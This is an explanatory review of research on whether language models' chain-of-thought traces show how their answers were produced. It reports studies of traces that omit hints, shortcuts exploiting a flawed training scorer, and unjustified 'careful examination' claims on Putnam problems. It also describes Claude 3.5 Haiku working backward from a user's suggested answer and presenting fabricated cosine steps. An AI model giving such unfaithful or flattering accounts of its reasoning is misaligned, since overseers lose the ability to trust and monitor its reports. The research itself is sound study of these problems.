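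When a score is used as evidence of an ability, the method matters even if the answer is fully justified. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the standards of psychological testing to language models and lists five kinds of evidence that a score measures what it is supposed to. One is evidence about the process behind the responses, which accuracy does not provide. Derivation-adjusted accuracy is an attempt to provide it, but it works only if experts can agree on which methods use the ability. The researchers who proposed it point out that it makes no sense for questions that test recall, where an early version of their auditor flagged 75.5% of solutions.

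The purposes can conflict even when a model breaks no rule. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that models may search the web and look up papers, so using the preprint was allowed. The solution is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro could have done the intended work, but good evidence that it could find and apply a result that an expert had missed.

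## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was produced?

A grader who marks a parse right or wrong is judging its text, which can show whether the trace is valid. A trace is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and it can have either property without the other. The table gives an example of each combination. Three come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The invalid but faithful example is invented.

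| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model finds the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64, as it writes | The model says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it used another method |
| Invalid | The model attaches "chased" to the wrong noun, writes down that parse, and answers from it | The model writes that it found a cosine with a calculator, but it has no calculator and apparently guessed |

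Stage labels can separate the rows of this table but not the columns. Suppose a model writes a perfect parse of "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" and answers that the dog chased the cat. It may have settled on that answer at the start, because dogs chase cats, and then written the parse. A written step can also be wrong while some other computation supplies the right number. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives the example of a model that writes 16 for the length of a triangle's longest side, then uses the correct length, 13, in a later step without noting the correction. The models trained on swapped traces are an extreme case, since they solved short problems while writing about unrelated ones.

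A model can also give the same answer with different written reasoning. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, asked six models the same questions in seven languages and compared traces that ended in right answers. On a scale where 0 means unrelated sentences and 1 means translations of each other, the similarity between steps across languages averaged only 0.50 to 0.63. Two English traces for paraphrases of a question were more similar. A model's stage labels could therefore depend on the language of the question, but the study doesn't show whether the underlying computation differs too.

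*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* sets four requirements for a faithful trace. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning, the trace must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last requirement makes faithfulness depend partly on whether the reasoning is valid. The paper calls soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason badly, but also calls all four requirements jointly necessary. For finding shortcuts, it is better to judge soundness separately, because a grader would want a faithful record even of a bad parse.

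### Cutting the trace short

One way to test a reasoning trace is to stop it early and ask for the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write full traces. They then went back to the end of each sentence, inserted a marker that closes the reasoning, and recorded the model's answer at that point. The last change in these answers shows where the answer settled.

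With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks. The table excludes changes that the model soon reversed.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
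| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 23.5% | 1,193 |

The study's title fits tool selection much better than mathematics, where the answer changed in about three-quarters of the traces. The token counts seem to leave out traces in which the answer never changed, so the figure for tool selection comes from about 12 of 1,000 traces. On three harder tests, including AIME 2026, models wrote 32% to 67% of their reasoning after their answer last changed.

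Text written after the last change of answer may be a real check, because a model that checks its answer and finds it correct leaves the same record as one that makes up a justification. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models that strongly favored one answer from the start mostly gave the same answer with and without a reasoning trace, but unfaithful traces were more common when models had only a weak preference. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor sign that a trace is unfaithful.

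With an embedded sentence, this test can show that a model had the right answer before it wrote a parse, in which case the answer can't have come originally from the written parse. But the model may have parsed the sentence internally as it read the question, and the test can't distinguish that from guessing.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the timing depends on the question's difficulty. They predicted a model's final answer from part of its trace by probing its internal activity, by forcing it to answer partway through, and by having another language model read the text. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the text pointed to an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved more gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe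 and the reading model gained accuracy differed by 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two question sets was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

Boppana and colleagues call the early MMLU reasoning "performative". This label may be too harsh, because they told the reader not to name an answer until the text indicated one. A model that favors option B and still works through C and D would look performative by this measure. They also found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially, so they probably reflect real uncertainty. It was less clear whether these passages and the shifts occurred at the same point in the trace.

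### Early confidence and planted shortcuts

A model may reach an answer early because it took a shortcut or because the question is easy. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* reduces this ambiguity by planting shortcuts. In one setting, the prompt gives the right answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In another, the right answer appears without explanation, for example as the question number, and training teaches the model to exploit it. In the third, the scoring program used in training has a flaw, such as accepting any multiple of 5.

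A trace counts as a shortcut if its answer passes with the hint but the model fails without it, or if the answer passes only because of the flaw. The researchers force the model to answer after each step and measure how concentrated its probabilities are on a few continuations. They treat high concentration early in the trace as a sign of a shortcut. This table compares their detector with GPT-4o reading the traces, both applied to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The score is F1, which is high only if a detector catches most shortcuts and most of its flags are right.

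| Planted shortcut | Mathematics: confidence | Mathematics: GPT-4o | Code: confidence | Code: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Unexplained answer in the prompt | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Flawed scoring program | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Confidence was clearly more informative than the text when training had taught the model the shortcut, but not much more informative when the hint was open. The labels are imperfect because the mathematics problems were hard, and a model could solve one without relying on the hint, then fail on another attempt with the hint removed. The detector should also work less well on easy sentences, because a model that parses them correctly will be confident early too.

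The same study tested two *reward models*, which score responses during training, on equal numbers of four kinds of response: right and wrong answers, each reached honestly or by a shortcut. Among the responses the models accepted, right answers were more common than honest reasoning, by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in code. The researchers conclude that reward models favor shortcut reasoning because it reads smoothly.

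The figures show only that these reward models scored right answers reached by shortcuts above honest wrong answers, not that they scored such answers above honest right ones. Honest right answers count toward both shares, so the gap equals the share of right answers reached by shortcuts minus the share of honest wrong answers. A reward model that scored only the answers would produce a gap in the same direction. Training with these reward models would still be a problem, because their rewards would do little to discourage shortcuts.

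### Corrupting a step

Changing a trace shows more directly whether the answer depends on it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in traces that had led a model to correct answers, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, an older open model. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

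| Test | Original accuracy | Ignored the change | Openly corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between ignoring and correcting the error is unreliable. Among the continuations that did not follow the error, the share counted as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge model's instructions. The figures in the last column are steadier, although human annotators disagreed with some of the labels on BIG-Bench Hard.

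The comparison also mixes two kinds of change, since Jia and Mu altered numbers on GSM8K and inserted misleading statements on the other tests. They therefore tried the missing combinations. Misleading statements on GSM8K led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers did so 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The task's difficulty for the model evidently mattered more than the kind of change.

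If a wrong number in the written reasoning doesn't affect a model's answer, the model may have solved the whole problem internally, or it may have recalculated the number from the question, which was still in its input. In the second case, the rest of the written reasoning may have helped produce the answer. Following a mistake isn't a sign of good reasoning, since a careful solver would notice it.

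*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a trace can be necessary. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and writes down the arrangement after each one. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, which gives B, A, C, D. Xin replaces that line with a different arrangement, such as C, A, B, D. If the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model that uses the written line will continue with C, A, D, B, while one that tracks the letters internally will write B, A, D, C.

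The largest Qwen3 models, with 14 billion parameters, followed the altered line to the end 97% to 100% of the time. The smallest did so only 16% to 18% of the time, but they also made many errors when nothing was altered. When the models had to answer without writing the steps, every capable model was at chance, about 4%, on problems with four or more swaps. The better 14-billion-parameter model solved 58% of two-swap problems without written steps and nearly all 24-swap problems with them. The task is artificial, and Xin chose it because it requires many steps in sequence, but the results refute the claim that written steps never affect the answer.

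A researcher could run the same test on an embedded sentence if the possible routes would give different answers. Take "The waiter that the mailman that the photographer seated photographed delivered mail." The photographer seated the mailman, the mailman photographed the waiter, and the waiter delivered mail. The researcher could replace the model's parse with one in which the waiter photographed the mailman, then ask what the waiter did.

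| Answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| photographed the mailman | the altered parse |
| delivered mail | a new parse of the sentence, or the habit of pairing the first noun with the last verb |
| seated someone | the association between waiters and seating people |

If the answer changes to match the altered parse, it depends on the written parse. But this would not show how the model normally produces its parses. The model might write that the photographer took the photograph because it associates photographers with taking photographs, then use that line to answer. Jia and Mu similarly say that their test covers the link from the trace to the answer, not the link from internal computation to the trace.

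### Planting a hint

In hint tests, researchers check whether a trace leaves out a cause of the answer. They ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases in which the hint changes the answer, and see whether the trace mentions the hint. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In an earlier experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts in which the correct option was in the same position in every example. The models often picked the option in that position, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

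The paper argues from such results that a trace alone is not enough to explain an answer. It also estimates that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning used traces as explanations in a way that depended on the traces being faithful. This percentage is approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts. The paper considers traces useful for communication and monitoring, but recommends that researchers test them before treating them as explanations.

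In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a trace that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They found that a hint could change the answer through the trace without appearing in it, for example by changing which steps the model wrote. In some models, more than half of the traces that had failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests.

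That is a fair objection to calling every such trace a fabrication, but it helps less with finding shortcuts, because the omitted cause may be the shortcut itself. Zaman and Srivastava also report that more sampling raised mentions of the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. This is only mildly reassuring if one mention among several traces is enough, because even a rare mention becomes likely over many attempts, as with Pass@K, and a user normally sees only one trace.

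In parsing, a hint test can show that a model used a suggested answer without mentioning it, but it can't show how the model parses a sentence without a hint. The familiar words a model might rely on are already in the sentence, so the closest equivalent to adding a hint is to change those words and keep the grammar, as in a matched pair.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions with no planted hint. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat is south of the river. It answered "no" to the first question 99% of the time, and the trace shown in the paper compares the hemispheres. It also answered "no" to the second 63% of the time. In one case, its written reasoning was that "south of" means little for places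 on different continents.

Across 4,834 pairs, the share with a systematic contradiction of this kind ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Reversing a question may lead a model to recall different facts, which would not make a trace unfaithful. But in a median of 18% of the contradictory pairs, models switched arguments without changing the facts, so recall can't explain those cases.

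### Illogical leaps in competition mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for correct answers with unjustified steps in solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. They kept the correct solutions, identified the steps the written argument depended on, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check each one, and reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

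One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation

2*a*<sup>*n*</sup> + 3*b*<sup>*n*</sup> = 4*c*<sup>*n*</sup>

has solutions in positive whole numbers. The answer is only *n* = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one set of values for *n* = 2 that failed, and announced that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. The trace contains no such examination.

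When the researchers generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed a leap, leaps appeared 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% overall. Memorization doesn't seem to explain every leap, because leaps also occurred on the 2024 exam, which was newer than the models' training data. Models trained to reason at length made fewer leaps.

These leaps are clearly invalid, but the evidence that they are unfaithful is weaker. The model may have tried one case and guessed the rest, in which case only its reference to a careful examination would be inaccurate. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the strongest models recognized the steps as illogical when asked separately, but a model can recognize an error in a new conversation without having detected it while writing. They conclude that traces are better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. Similarly, a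 correct parse doesn't prove that the model used it, though a wrong one is a reason to check the answer.

### Looking inside the model

Studies of a model's internals can test whether its written reasoning shows how it produced the answer, which the other methods leave open. Lindsey and colleagues built a simplified copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced which internal features influenced which, and checked the main influences by suppressing features in the original model. They found that the model used two parallel routes to compute 36 + 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

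The model described carrying the one only after giving its one-word answer, so the case is not evidence about reasoning written before an answer. A model that first writes out the digits and the carry may well use them, as the box-swapping models used their written arrangements.

In another case from the study, the model did write misleading steps before its answer. It had to multiply 5 by a cosine it could not calculate, and the user suggested that the result was 4. Internally, the model worked backward, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the user suggested a different answer, the steps changed to match.

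A model can also work through intermediate steps internally rather than rely only on a shortcut. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, though a direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. These are selected successes from 2025 research on an older model, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

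Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that choose which rule to apply. They studied *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in a text. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the content of certain rules, so that the right next step named a different rule in each. They then copied the activity of selected heads from one run into the other and measured how far the preference between the two rules moved:

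share restored = (*P* − *C*) / (*O* − *C*)

Here *O* is the preference for the original rule on the original prompt, *C* is the same preference on the changed prompt, and *P* is the preference on the changed prompt after copying. If *O* is 4, *C* is −2 and *P* is 3, copying restores 5/6, or 83%, of the difference.

For each kind of decision, about 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the difference in choosing a premise or a rule. Accuracy on two logic tests, including PrOntoQA, collapsed when the main heads for all the decisions were switched off, but switching off as many heads at random had little effect. This is good evidence that, on these tasks, the choice of rule in the trace came from components that responded to the rules' content. It is less certain that these heads serve only logical reasoning, because switching them off also hurt general knowledge, and setting a head's activity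 to zero can disrupt a model in other ways.

The damaged models still wrote traces in the correct format, with premises, rules and conclusions in their usual places. A grader would have found the damage by checking the content of each stage, but not by checking only that each stage was present.

Similar experiments have examined sentence structure. In "the cat that the dog chased", the reader has to connect "cat" with the empty place after "chased", which linguists call a *filler-gap dependency*. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* found that several constructions of this kind share a localized mechanism in the early to middle layers. It found no shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question. A model may therefore have a general procedure for one part of grammar but not for another.

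The words in a sentence still affect how this mechanism operates. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on Pythia-6.9B, an open model, in which interventions had stronger effects when the two sentences' subjects were both animate or both inanimate. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compares sentences such as "I know what he looked down and saw", which sounds natural, with "I know what he hates art and loves", which doesn't. Models used the same filler-gap mechanism in both kinds of sentence but blocked it to different degrees depending on the words. People's judgments vary with the words in the same way, so this sensitivity isn't necessarily a shortcut.

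Finding such a mechanism proves that a model can track the relation, but the model may not have done so for a particular answer. Reading its internal activity can't settle whether it did, because a probe may detect information the model never uses, or something other than its intended target, as the probe of reasoning validity may have done. The more direct test is to alter the mechanism while the model answers a question about the waiter sentence and see whether the answer changes as expected from the grammar.
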